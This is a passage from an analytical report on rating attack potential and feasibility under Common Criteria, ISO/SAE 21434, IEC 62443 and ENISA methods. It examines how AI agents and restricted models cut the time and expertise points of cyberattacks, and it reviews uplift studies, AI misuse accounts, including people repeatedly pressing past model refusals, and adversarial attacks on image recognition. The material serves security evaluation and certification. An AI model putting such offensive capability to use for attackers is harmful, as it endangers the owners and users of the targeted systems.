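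A TAF does not by itself require an independent laboratory to confirm the result. Wooderson asks whether linking CALs to independent evaluation would be worthwhile, since it would make products easier to compare, but notes the usual complaints that evaluation is slow, expensive and hard to scale to the variety of parts in a car.

Work on PAS 8475 began in November 2022 and has run late. In December 2025, Wooderson (2025), in *Update on ISO/SAE PAS 8475 and TR 8477*, expected publication in the first quarter of 2026, with TAF in an informative annex. The German standards body DIN lists ISO/SAE's *Road vehicles* (2026), dated July, as a draft, and in October Breier and Hou described the document as "under publication". Once published, it will be valid for three years and can be extended once for another three. Krzeszewski (2025) presented the work as a precursor to a second edition of ISO/SAE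 21434, but manufacturers still use the August 2021 edition.

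## Whether a rating of effort can stand in for likelihood

Some engineers use the attack feasibility ratings of ISO/SAE 21434 as a substitute for likelihood. In *TARA 2.0 for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, Benyahya, Collen and colleagues (2025) score each kind of effort from 0 to 3 and say that a smaller value means a more likely attack. They prefer the attack potential method on the grounds that it considers attackers' intentions, although none of its five factors measures intent.

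People who make this substitution rarely argue for it. The argument would have to go roughly like this:

1. The more effort an attack takes, the fewer people can carry it out.
2. The fewer people can carry it out, the fewer will try.
3. Ranking attacks by effort therefore ranks them by how often they will happen, and adding the impact ranks the risks.

A rating of effort can plausibly stand in for likelihood on average, since far more people own a laptop than a focused ion beam. But it fails for some very important attacks.

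### Three attacks that break the link

Suppose only ten groups in the world can extract the key that a payment network uses to approve transfers. If eight of them want the money and each tries once a month, the network faces 96 attempts a year. A hundred thousand people might be able to break into a hobbyist's weather station, but perhaps two a year will try. The attack on the payment key is attempted about fifty times as often, even though it takes much more effort.

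A valuable target also increases the number of able attackers, because people who lack the skill can hire it. *Methodology for Sectoral Cybersecurity Assessments* (Andrukiewicz, Atallah and colleagues, 2021), a report for ENISA, describes a criminal market where such people pay specialists, sometimes with a share of the proceeds. It also advises planners to assume that a state with a strong motive will probably develop the means. Ability therefore depends partly on motivation, and the assumption that few people can carry out a hard attack is least reliable when the target is valuable.

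An attack can also be easy but unlikely. The brake attack through a car's diagnostic port has high feasibility and a risk value of 5, but very few people want to kill a driver, and those who do have simpler methods. Suppose a thief can also clone the same model's key. This requires a week (1 point), an expert (6), specialised equipment (4) and "moderate" access (4), for a total of 15 points. Feasibility is medium, and with a major impact the risk value is 3. But key cloning could be thousands of times more common than the brake attack, because thieves can sell the cars.

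The manufacturer may still be right to fix the brakes first, because a death is worse than a theft. But the matrix would rank the two attacks in the same order even if nobody ever attempted the brake attack. The impact rating doesn't correct this, because it measures the victim's loss, and motivation depends on the attacker's gain.

The last case is an attack that is hard to find but easy to repeat. If an expert spends five months finding a flaw in a popular router with public information and an ordinary computer, the attack scores 21 points in the Common Criteria table, but repeating it from a published script scores 0. The number of attempts will depend on how hard the attack is to repeat, which supports Breier and Hou's proposal to rate the attacker who follows a known method. They make an exception if evidence shows that the difficult preparatory work must be redone for each new unit.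 They also reconsider what evidence a rating needs when someone publishes an attack on the same family of components.

### Different routes to the same prize

Effort is a much better guide to likelihood when the attacks being compared lead to the same result. A thief who wants a particular key gains the same from it however they obtain it, so they will normally choose the easiest route.

Breier and Hou define this comparison exactly and call it dominance. One attack path dominates another if it can cause at least the same damage and requires no more of any of the five factors. For example, reading a key through an open debugging port takes a proficient attacker up to a week with standard equipment, while extracting it from the chip's power consumption takes an expert up to a month with specialised equipment. If both attacks need the same information and access, the port attack dominates.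 Anyone who can do the power analysis can also use the port, so fewer people can carry out the harder attack.

Once engineers have closed the port, they should reassess, because power analysis may then be the easiest route. Sometimes they can't remove the easier route. For example, the bus protocol lets any connected device flood a controller's network segment with messages, so an attacker who disturbs the controller's chip only to make it restart gains nothing more. Breier and Hou accept a written argument instead of laboratory tests in such a case.

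Even when several routes lead to the same target, attackers don't always take the easiest. An intelligence service may prefer a slower route that leaves no trace. Andrukiewicz and colleagues include the need to avoid detection among 17 characteristics of attackers, and they find no equivalent for it in the Common Criteria scoring method.

Using the most feasible path for each threat scenario, as ISO/SAE 21434 suggests, is therefore reasonable. Problems arise when a company uses the resulting ratings to rank different threat scenarios, as it did with the brakes and the stolen key.

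### Adding up ordered categories

Dominance uses only the order of the levels within each factor, so it needs no points. But it cannot compare two attacks when each is harder on a different factor. The automotive table allows 1,280 combinations of levels, and dominance can order only about 18% of the pairs of combinations. Real attacks aren't spread evenly over the table, so the share in practice may differ.

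For all the other pairs, the result depends on how heavily each factor is weighted relative to the others. The Common Criteria table adds 3 points for replacing a proficient attacker with an expert, the same as for extending the work from one month to two. Supplying an expert would be trivial for a company that already employs some, while a lone amateur might need years of study to become one.

Consider two attacks with the same total:

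| Factor | Attack A | Points | Attack B | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to six months | 17 | Up to one day | 0 |
| Expertise | Layman | 0 | Proficient | 3 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public | 0 | Confined to teams at the developer | 7 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited | 0 | Unlimited | 0 |
| Equipment | Standard | 0 | Bespoke | 7 |
| **Total** | | **17** | | **17** |

Attacks A and B both need Moderate attack potential under the Common Criteria and have medium feasibility under ISO/SAE 21434. Almost anyone could carry out A, but few people would keep at it for six months. Hardly anyone could carry out B, though an engineer at the developer who has the documents and the test equipment could finish it in a day. Despite the equal scores, a patient teenager would find A easier and the engineer would find B easier. Changing keys regularly might stop A, while B calls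 for tighter control of staff and equipment.

The tie also depends on the points assigned to each level. If each level added one point, A would score 3 and B would score 5. If the committee doubled the points for time, A would score 34 and B would still score 17. Both changes keep the levels of every factor in the same order, so the categories alone do not determine which attack is harder.

A single assumption can also change a score by more than the width of a grade. The automotive bands for medium and low feasibility are 6 and 5 points wide, while in the electromagnetic pulse example from Breier and Hou, assuming that the attacker already knows the method lowers the score by 16 points.

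The tables can still be useful. They are conventions that committees can adjust with experience, and an attack that scores 25 is probably harder for most people than one that scores 5. But a score of 20 doesn't mean that an attack is twice as hard or half as likely as one that scores 10.

### Whether two raters would agree

A convention works best if different people apply it the same way. No published study appears to have given several raters the same attacks and measured how closely their attack potential scores matched.

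Breier and Hou cite Greiner and colleagues, who report that the method gives inconsistent results in the car industry and that analysts interpret the window of opportunity very differently. Röttgermann and colleagues also expect experts to choose different levels and concede that a numerical scheme can't remove this uncertainty.

The nearest measurements concern CVSS, the scoring system for software flaws. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023), 196 professional users scored common types of vulnerability. They were inconsistent about the attack vector, whether a user has to do something, and whether the damage spreads beyond the vulnerable component. In a follow-up nine months later, 68% of 59 volunteers from the same group changed at least one severity rating. The 68% is a share of people, so the share of ratings that changed could be much lower.

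*The Effect of Security Education and Expertise on Security Assessments* (2018) describes an experiment in which 73 people scored 30 vulnerabilities each. Of the 2,190 assessments, 1,924 were complete and valid, and the raters felt confident in only 39% of those. Among professionals the share was 48%. This low confidence suggests that many of the scores were close calls, though it doesn't show that the raters disagreed.

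Rating attack potential could be harder than scoring a flaw with CVSS. CVSS users choose from a few options for a flaw already described, while attack potential raters must also estimate how many months an unknown attacker would need. Abouelnaga and Jakobs write that ISO/SAE 21434 does not explain precisely what its rating values mean or how to assign them. Smartcard laboratories share catalogues of rated attacks and have a certification body that checks their work, so they probably agree with one another more closely than car engineers do.

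Disagreement matters because an estimated score can decide whether evaluators run a test. Under the Common Criteria methodology (2022), evaluators at AVA_VAN.2 need not test a suspected weakness if their analysis indicates that only an attacker with more than Basic attack potential could exploit it, and they report it as a residual vulnerability. If they have overestimated the effort required, the product may pass without the test that would have exposed the mistake.

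The same methodology requires laboratories to record all five factors for every exploitable or residual vulnerability. Certification bodies therefore already have the material to study how closely laboratories agree. They could send the description of one attack to several laboratories and compare the scores.

Benyahya and colleagues found that six of the seven steps in a TARA depend on expert opinion, so they add an "objectivity index" to the result. The experts rate four things from 0 to 1: their certainty, the extent of peer review, their use of measurable tools and their impartiality. The index is the average, so a team that gives itself 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 1.0 gets 0.7. The index makes weak evidence more visible, but it doesn't measure agreement. Two teams could each score 0.9 and still rate the same attack two levels apart. A biased expert may also sincerely claim to be impartial.

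### How ENISA's method combines probability and attack potential

Andrukiewicz and colleagues treat likelihood and effort separately, then use both to choose an assurance level. Their method is for whole sectors, such as mobile networks or payment services, whose members want to know how strictly to certify the products they rely on.

The members first describe what could go wrong and rate the impact from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). They then rate the probability from 1 to 5, using past incidents where they have them and information about attackers' motives, means and opportunities where they don't. A matrix combines the two ratings into a risk class from 1 to 5. The matrix is designed to err toward higher classes because low probabilities are easy to misjudge. A catastrophic incident gets class 5 no matter how improbable it is, and 17 of the 25 possible combinations give class 4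 or 5.

Separately, the members estimate the attack potential of the likely attackers for each product and find the AVA_VAN level that would withstand them. The assurance level is the higher of the two results:

| | Bus ticketing system | Emergency call network |
|---|---|---|
| Impact | Minor (2) | Catastrophic (5) |
| Probability | Unlikely (2) | Highly unlikely (1) |
| Risk class | 3 | 5 |
| Likely attackers | Skilled, with significant resources | Skilled, with limited resources |
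| Level needed to resist them | AVA_VAN.4 | AVA_VAN.3 |
| **Assurance level** | **4** | **5** |

The examples are invented, but their values follow the method. The attackers' ability sets the minimum security level. A high risk can raise the level above that minimum, but a low probability cannot lower it below. Sector members may depart from this rule if they document their reasons. The rule does not require anyone to infer likelihood from effort, so it avoids the main error in the argument that effort can stand in for likelihood.

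The method for estimating attack potential is less convincing. Andrukiewicz and colleagues rate an attacker's means as the lowest of three ratings (equipment, knowledge and methods), which makes sense because an attacker needs all three. If the attacker's funds are rated higher, they use that rating instead, since the attacker can buy what is missing. But they then average means, motive and opportunity, counting low as 1, medium as 3 and high as 5, so a strong motive can make up for missing skill. An attacker rated high on motive, medium on opportunity and low on means gets (5 + 3 + 1) / 3 = 3, the level described as "skilled" with "significant resources".

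For products that will go through a Common Criteria evaluation, Andrukiewicz and colleagues recommend another method until experience shows that the two methods give consistent results. It leaves out motive and uses the highest level the attacker reaches in expertise, knowledge, resources or opportunity. This could overrate some attackers. For example, a layman with bespoke equipment would reach the top level, which has no corresponding AVA_VAN level. Andrukiewicz and colleagues suggest defending against attackers at that level by combining several products certified at AVA_VAN.5, but warn that this may only slow an attack enough for someone to notice and respond.

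### Estimating attackers, attempts and success rates

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, estimate the quantities that effort ratings omit. Their model, from December 2025, calculates expected damage per year as

number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per success

In an invented example, 50 groups each make 20 attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success causes a million dollars of damage. That makes 20 successes and 20 million dollars of damage a year. If a new tool doubles the number of groups, the attempts per group and the chance of success, the annual damage rises eightfold to 160 million dollars. An effort rating might drop by one grade, or not change if the score stayed within the same band.

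Murray and colleagues modelled nine kinds of attack. For each, they used threat intelligence and past cases to estimate the risk without AI, then estimated how the four numbers would change if attackers used AI systems with given scores on two sets of hacking tasks, Cybench and BountyBench. Nine security experts made these estimates for one scenario, discussed their disagreements and estimated again. Language models playing the role of experts supplied estimates at a larger scale, and a human expert checked these for implausible values. A computer then drew many random values from the estimated ranges to produce a distribution of total risk.

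In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems of the time increased the estimated risk. No single factor explained the increase across the scenarios, so a rating that covers only the difficulty of an attack would miss part of the increase. Murray and colleagues object on similar grounds to AI companies' practice of adding safeguards when a model reaches a certain capability, because a capability threshold doesn't measure the resulting harm.

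But the human experts disagreed much more about numbers of attackers, attempts and damage than about probabilities of success. This is partly because a success rate of 20% can increase at most fivefold, while the number of attackers has no such limit. Still, the disagreement supports the evaluators' decision to leave those quantities out of a certificate. The language models also tended to predict smaller increases than the humans for these quantities, so automating the estimates doesn't remove the disagreement. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions. Their model is more useful for identifying the assumption people disagree about, which a single grade such as "medium" would hide.

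### Where likelihood returns in the three standards

All three standards avoid estimating the frequency of attacks, but each one brings likelihood back at some point:

| | Common Criteria | IEC 62443 | ISO/SAE 21434 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What receives the grade | A product's resistance, set by the easiest successful attack found | The security functions of a zone or product, in seven areas | The ease of each attack path |
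| How assessors determine it | A laboratory attacks the product and scores the effort | Assessors compare the functions with a list | Engineers estimate it, and no independent laboratory has to confirm it |
| Where likelihood returns | In the customer's choice of level | In the attacker's motivation and the owner's risk assessment | In the risk matrix, where feasibility takes its place |

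## How AI tools change the scores of human attackers

An attack potential score depends heavily on the time and skill an attack requires, and AI tools can reduce both. The most important tools are AI agents, which are language models connected to other software. An agent can read code, run commands, examine the results and choose the next step without waiting for a person. The Common Criteria points table dates from 2022, before such agents were of much use to attackers, and has no row for them.

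### Where an agent belongs in the table

A rating could count an AI agent as saved time, as a substitute for expertise or as equipment. O'Donoghue's group of attack experts has provisionally listed agentic AI under time. This suits an expert who could have read the code alone and now reads it faster, but it suits a novice less well, because a novice might never finish without the agent. For the novice, the agent replaces expertise and belongs in the equipment row, which already covers software such as attack scripts.

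Evaluators should score the person and the tool as one combination. If an agent lets a layman do an expert's work, the expertise score falls from 6 points to 0, and the agent adds the points for its equipment grade. An evaluator who kept the 6 points and also added the agent's points would be scoring an expert who has the agent. Such attackers exist, but the rating depends on the successful attack with the lowest total score.

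O'Donoghue's group also wants to split expertise into general skill in software analysis and experience with the type of product. Agents probably supply more of the general skill, because much of what specialists know about a particular developer's countermeasures is never published online. An attack on an unusual product might therefore keep some of its expertise points.

An AI agent can reduce the access an attacker needs by speeding up the attack, though it can't get the attacker past a guard. If the work at a terminal shrinks from two days to three hours, the rating for window of opportunity falls from "moderate" (4 points) to "easy" (1 point).

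### The remote flaw rescored

In the earlier example of a remote flaw in a network product, an expert needed up to a month and the attack scored 10 points. Suppose instead that a novice gives the task to a publicly available agent and has a working attack within a day. If only a model restricted to selected users is good enough, that model seems to count as bespoke equipment, which CCMB's table defines as equipment that is custom-made, controlled or very expensive.

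| Factor | Expert without AI | Novice with a public agent | Novice with a restricted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Expertise | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Knowledge of the TOE | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Window of opportunity | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Equipment | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| **Total** | **10** | **0** | **7** |

Both AI scores are below 10, so the product fails at every AVA_VAN level, and calling the model bespoke doesn't save it. The label matters more for a harder flaw. Take one that an expert needs five months to find and exploit, and assume that a novice with AI needs up to a month:

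| Attacker | Points | Highest AVA_VAN level the product can meet |
|---|---|---|
| Expert without AI | 15 + 6 = 21 | AVA_VAN.4 |
| Novice with a restricted model | 4 + 7 = 11 | AVA_VAN.2 |
| Novice with a public agent | 4 | None |

This product would lose its last level when the AI company opened the model to everyone, even though neither the product nor the attack had changed. The score would depend on a release policy that no certification body controls.

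An evaluator could reasonably object to rating the model "bespoke". Nobody built it for this attack, and thousands of employees at the selected organisations may be able to use it, lend out an account or lose a password. If the evaluator chose "specialised" instead, the model would add 4 points, bringing the total to 8, and the product would fail.

The rating changes even more on the automotive scale, because it starts out looking safe. The remote attack on a car's telematics unit scored 23 points, which means low feasibility and a risk value of 3. If a novice could do the same work in a day, the attack would score 0 or 7, either of which means high feasibility and a risk value of 5.

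### Whether a novice can really do it

All these low scores assume that an untrained person can direct an agent through a complete attack. The research organisation RAND examined this assumption twice and got very different results.

The first study, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026), describes a randomised trial run for the UK's AI Security Institute between September 2025 and January 2026. The 157 participants tried to complete three chains of attack steps, covering network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Half could use AI models of the time, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, and the other half worked without AI.

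Access to AI made no statistically significant difference to most completion rates. Hardly anyone finished the harder chains, with or without it. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI, but this difference was not statistically significant. AI helped mostly at the start, by giving novices enough basic skill or motivation to continue. Half of the participants with AI encountered refusals, and 40% of those participants had to follow up at least three times.

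In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, running Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6. It solved each challenge in under an hour, at a total cost of less than $20. The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and the supervisors did little beyond handling processes that had stopped responding. In one case, a model used progress that a different model had already made on the target.

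Unlike the earlier randomised trial, the retest had no novices and no control group. Both the models and the way of using them had changed, and the retest doesn't show how much each change contributed. It does, however, show that the earlier participants' difficulties were a poor guide to what an attacker could do a few months later.

Even the first result is weaker evidence about attack potential than it appears, because participants had eight hours. In the Common Criteria table, a layman who needs a whole week with public information and ordinary equipment scores only 1 point. A novice can therefore fail for eight hours at an attack that the table still rates as Basic.

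The challenges were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the attacker has to retrieve a hidden piece of text from a deliberately vulnerable system. Nobody defended the systems, and Sperisen and colleagues want future tests to include defenders. The lack of defenders limits how far the retest's results apply to break-ins at real companies. It matters less for product certification, because a laboratory also attacks a product that nobody is defending. But unlike a challenge, which always has a solution, a certified product may have no easy flaw.

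In a large competition, Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking exercises, compared 120 teams using AI agents with 958 human-only teams on 36 challenges. Unlike the evidence above, IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports large productivity gains for experienced teams and weaker results for less skilled ones. According to Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*, teams registered as either AI or human-only, so the two groups may have differed in more than their tools.

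If AI mainly speeds up experts, the expertise points stay and only the time points fall. An expert who finds the remote flaw in a week instead of a month scores 7, which is still too low for any level. Whether AI speeds up experts or lets novices do the work matters more for the five-month flaw. An expert who finishes in a month with AI scores 10 and the product keeps AVA_VAN.2, while a novice with a public agent would lower the score to 4.

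### What a restricted model could do

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave it to a limited group of companies and open-source developers so that they could fix their software first. CERT-EU, the security team of the EU institutions, reports in *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery* that the group consisted of twelve launch partners and over 40 other organisations.

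*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview in the evening for an attack that would run their code on a remote machine, and had a working one by morning. Engineers at an AI company are not typical laymen, but they would not count as security experts either. In a test on known flaws in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits in several hundred attempts, compared with two for Opus 4.6.

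One of Mythos Preview's attacks shows that a restricted model and a skilled person can add about the same number of points to an attack's score. Mythos Preview found and exploited a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, an operating system used on servers, in several hours and without human help after the first request. The flaw gave complete control of a machine that shared files over the network. A security company had also used the older Opus 4.6 to exploit the flaw, but only with human guidance. A novice with Mythos Preview would score 7 because the model would count as bespoke equipment. If guiding Opus took an expert up to a week, that would also score 7.

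Mythos Preview also weakens the argument that an attacker would need confidential source code. Carlini and colleagues describe giving the model a program without its source, having it reconstruct plausible code, and then searching that code for flaws. A laboratory now has a stronger case for giving 0 points instead of 7 for knowledge of the target.

After several thousand scans of the Linux kernel, Mythos Preview had found flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely, but the kernel's layered defences prevented it from turning any of them into a working remote attack.

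Most of these results come from the company that makes the model. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and separated finding flaws from exploiting them. On a combined index of about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test exploitation, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months. This lead measures progress between models, so evaluators can't subtract seven months from an attack's elapsed time.

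The gain in finding flaws was less clear. At 21 organisations, recorded high and critical vulnerabilities exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in model credits, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with as much spending. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability in curl, a heavily checked program. Elapsed time in the Common Criteria covers both finding and exploiting a flaw, so a model that improves only exploitation removes only part of that time. Elapsed time would then drop most for flaws already published.

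The equipment score depends on whether cheaper models can find the same flaws, because an attack that needs only a public model does not earn the points for bespoke equipment. The security company AISLE claimed that even small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had presented. A critic in the discussion of *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* replied that even leading models failed to identify them without hints in another company's experiment. Recognising a flaw in a short piece of code is much easier than finding it among thousands of files, so AISLE's result alone would not justify removing the points.

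They probably won't last long in any case. In July 2026, ENISA (2026) expected open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to reach a similar level within 9 to 12 months. CERT.at, Austria's national response team, expected this within a few months (*On the cyber-security implications of current LLMs*, 2026).

### Rented models and the price of equipment

The smartcard rules grade equipment mainly by purchase price, with limits at 10,000 and 200,000 euros. But users can't buy a closed AI model. They subscribe or pay for the amount of text it processes, so the cost depends on how one counts.

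Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos Preview about a thousand times on the OpenBSD operating system for less than $20,000 in total. The run that found the most serious flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed. If evaluators treated usage fees as a purchase price, $50 would count as standard equipment and $20,000 as specialised. The larger sum is the better estimate for identification, because the finder also has to pay for the failed runs. Someone who repeats the attack from a script doesn't have to pay for any of these runs.

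ENISA grades bespoke equipment more leniently if attackers can rent it, which makes sense for a machine that few people can afford to buy. The obstacle to using a restricted AI model is getting the provider's permission rather than the price, so low rental fees alone don't make it available to criminals. A sensible rule would grade access to the model first and consider the price only if access is open.

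Whether the model counts as bespoke equipment can change a smartcard's grade. The earlier side-channel attack scored 23 points. Suppose AI lets a proficient attacker find it within a week, when it would otherwise take an expert up to a month. The identification score falls by 3 points for expertise and 1 for time, which lowers the total to 19 and the card's grade from Enhanced-Basic to Basic. If the model counts as bespoke, the equipment score for identification rises from 3 to 5, so the total is 21 and the card stays at Enhanced-Basic. In both cases the 10 exploitation points remain, because someone still has to measure each card with an oscilloscope.

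### HAWK as a test of time and expertise

HAWK is a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. In July 2026 it was a candidate in a competition run by the US standards agency NIST and had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how one researcher and Mythos Preview found a much faster attack in about 60 hours, at a usage cost of about $100,000.

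HAWK's security depends on a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Mythos Preview found a symmetry in that lattice that nobody had exploited. For HAWK-256, a small version of the scheme, exploiting the symmetry cut the expected work of recovering a key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸ operations, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remain impractical to attack, though they are much weaker than their designers intended.

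HAWK is an algorithm that nobody had deployed, but scoring the attack on HAWK-256 as if it were a certified product shows how AI tools change the factors. Experts reviewed HAWK for two years without finding the attack, which suggests it would take more than six months of expert work. That scores at least 25 points, 19 for elapsed time and 6 for expertise, though the figure is rough because the reviewers weren't working on HAWK full time. With Mythos Preview, the attack took 60 hours, which scores 1 for elapsed time, and the model scores 7 as bespoke equipment.

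Expertise is harder to rate. The researcher had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in lattices, and mostly gave advice on project management, such as how to keep track of ideas. If the researcher is rated "proficient", the total is 11 and a product would meet AVA_VAN.2, but a rating of "layman" lowers the total to 8, which is too low to meet any AVA_VAN level.

*Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a cryptographer's commentary, points out that the attack combined well-known tools more thoroughly than anyone had before and needed no fundamentally new mathematics. Attack potential ratings assign points for time and expertise on the assumption that such thoroughness requires a lot of both. That assumption may fail for many products that few specialists have examined.

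AI tools also make it easier to reduce elapsed time by spending money. Several agents worked on HAWK together, and one made the key idea work after another had dismissed it as infeasible. The table counts calendar time, so 60 hours scores 1 point regardless of how many agents were working. Human teams can divide work too, but an attacker can't hire a hundred cryptographers for a weekend. The $100,000 spent affects the score only if evaluators count it as equipment. A factor for total spending would describe such attacks better.

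Checking a result can take longer than finding it. Anthropic's second finding, an impractical attack on a weakened version of the AES cipher, took the model a week to discover and two researchers nearly a month to verify. Attackers can usually avoid this work because they can confirm that an attack works by running it. Anyone can run the HAWK code, which according to The Hacker News (2026) should recover a HAWK-256 key in about three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server.

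False alarms also burden defenders more than attackers, because a defender has to investigate each report, while an attacker can try them all and keep the one that works. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that Palo Alto Networks, a security company, saw about 30% false positives with Mythos and two other models.

### Skill as a sign of a dangerous attacker

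Anthropic has also studied people who used its generally available models for attacks. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses 832 accounts that the company banned between March 2025 and March 2026. It gives each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the attacker's profile, the model's contribution and the actual or possible harm.

Between the first and second halves of that year, the share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% to 56%. The attacker's technical sophistication correlated only weakly with the rest of the risk score (r = 0.28), accounting for about 8% of the variation. Using AI to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network was a better sign of a high risk score. The 54 accounts that did so averaged 56.4, compared with 46.8 overall.

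These are accounts that Anthropic caught and had enough information to classify, and better detection may explain part of the increase. The score also measures how concerning the misuse was and doesn't predict whether an attack would succeed. The weak correlation therefore doesn't refute the expertise factor, which measures the skill an attack requires rather than the skill an attacker has.

AI tools are a more direct problem for IEC 62443 because a novice with a good agent doesn't fit a single security level. The novice has generic skills and low resources, which fit SL 2, but sophisticated means, which start at SL 3. The same is true of the teenager who ran a published exploit against a chemical plant.

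### How certification bodies are responding

Certification bodies have begun to discuss the problem but have not published new point values for AI. The draft software ratings from O'Donoghue's group place publicly accessible tools at the low level and home-made or adapted tools at the medium level. An agent that writes tools on request would make these levels harder to tell apart, because a novice could use a public product to get tools made for one target.

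The 2026 Common Criteria conference (ICCC), held in Rome from 28 September to 1 October, included a panel called *AI Cybersecurity Evaluation*. The panel's abstract listed the calculation of attack potential among the subjects that AI is reshaping. It also included the reliability of AI-assisted analysis, data protection and the danger that evaluators lose their skills. According to the programme, the head of Italy's certification body led the panel, and one of the speakers edits ISO/IEC 25959, an emerging standard on AI and security evaluation. No account of the discussion appears to be public, so it is unclear whether the panel proposed any change to the points.

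Italian officials prepared two other talks for the ICCC. The abstract of *Rethinking the Common Criteria Certifications in the Artificial Intelligence Era* (2026) favoured adapting certification over replacing it. *A New Way (Undiscovered) to Evaluate, Certify and Maintain Products* (2026) was more critical of present practice. Its abstract argued that patching has become less effective because attackers can use AI to compare the old and new versions of a program within minutes and find new vulnerabilities.

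Laboratories can use the same AI tools as attackers, and a more thorough search for vulnerabilities makes a new certificate more reliable. But developers lend laboratories confidential source code and may not allow them to send it to an AI company's servers. A laboratory limited to models on its own computers could have a weaker search tool than attackers do.

### What an existing certificate still means

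A certificate does not change when a new AI model appears, and it stays valid for a long time compared with the pace of AI. sec-certs' *Comparing certificates* shows a French smartcard platform and a German network device whose 2025 certificates are valid until 2030. If ENISA's forecast is right, open-weight models will match Mythos Preview about three years before these certificates expire.

The laboratory's files may not show which products are most exposed. FMV, the Swedish defence agency that houses the national certification body, requires evaluators to report residual vulnerabilities only in the grade just above the one they tested. At AVA_VAN.2, evaluators therefore report attacks that need Enhanced-Basic potential but don't consider those that need Moderate potential or more. If AI reduces a 15-point attack, which is rated Moderate, to 5 points, the files may contain no record of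 it.

A search of public vulnerability databases goes out of date quickly. The Swedish Certification Body for IT Security's *Scheme Note 22* (2022) tells evaluators to repeat the search if 30 days or more have passed before the final report. CERT-EU cites a Google estimate that attackers exploited flaws an average of 63 days after disclosure in 2018 and now exploit them an average of seven days before it, because they often strike before a patch exists. Repeating the search more often doesn't help evaluators find flaws that are not yet in the databases.

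The European scheme allows a reassessment when the threat environment changes, but there could be so many new flaws that certification bodies would have to choose which products to examine again. One company told ENISA that its officially recorded vulnerabilities had risen from about 80 in the first quarter of 2025 to nearly 500 in the first quarter of 2026.

Knowing which factors produced each score would help buyers choose between products. Carlini and colleagues expect protections to weaken most if they only make an attack tedious, because models work through tedious steps quickly. They expect hard barriers to keep their value. Two products could both have passed AVA_VAN.5 on an attack worth 25 points. If the points came from seven months of expert work on public software (19 + 6), a publicly available AI agent could remove all of them, leaving the product with no rating. If they came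 from an expert, difficult access and several pieces of bespoke hardware (6 + 10 + 9), replacing the expert would still leave 19, and the product would drop to AVA_VAN.3. A certificate shows only the level, so a buyer would have to ask the developer where the points came from.

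## Rating attacks on machine-learning products

AI also changes the products that laboratories have to evaluate. A camera that recognises faces or road signs usually relies on deep learning. Developers give a large network many example images and adjust its numerical weights until most of its answers are right. An attacker can make such a network fail without finding a programming error. The best-known method is the adversarial example, an input altered so that the network misclassifies it. A sticker on a stop sign might make a car's software identify it as a speed limit sign.

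A working group is drafting a points table for rating attacks on machine-learning products, as ISO/IEC 25959. The table is for deep-learning image recognition, and ISO/IEC lists face recognition, autonomous driving and video surveillance as its main uses. Other fields are free to adopt it.

### Why image recognition needs its own table

The standard is justified partly by how much evaluators have to read. For deep learning, searching public sources largely means reading research papers. ISO/IEC counted about 2,750 papers from 2022 to 2024 with "adversarial attacks" in the title, 613 with "poisoning attacks", which corrupt the data a model learns from, and 568 with "deep learning privacy". By comparison, only 57 had "buffer overflow", an old kind of programming error. At ten minutes each, the 2,750 papers alone would take one evaluator more than eleven working weeks, while a low-assurance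 evaluation should be finished in a few months.

Evaluators do have a lot of papers to read, and they could use attack potential to shorten the list. The comparison with buffer overflows is a little unfair, though, because people usually report those in vulnerability databases rather than in papers with the term in the title. The evaluators' manual, Common Criteria's *CEM:2022* (2022), already tells them to consider the expected attack potential when they decide how widely to search. A laboratory that tests against Basic attackers could set aside papers whose attacks require much higher attack potential.

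ISO/IEC sees two obstacles to rating attacks on machine-learning products with the general table. The table contains nothing specific to deep learning, and its four grades (Basic, Enhanced-Basic, Moderate and High) do not match the three assurance levels in the EU's Cybersecurity Act (basic, substantial and high). The second obstacle looks smaller, because EUCC, the EU's Common Criteria scheme, already counts AVA_VAN.1 and AVA_VAN.2 as "substantial" and the levels above them as "high".

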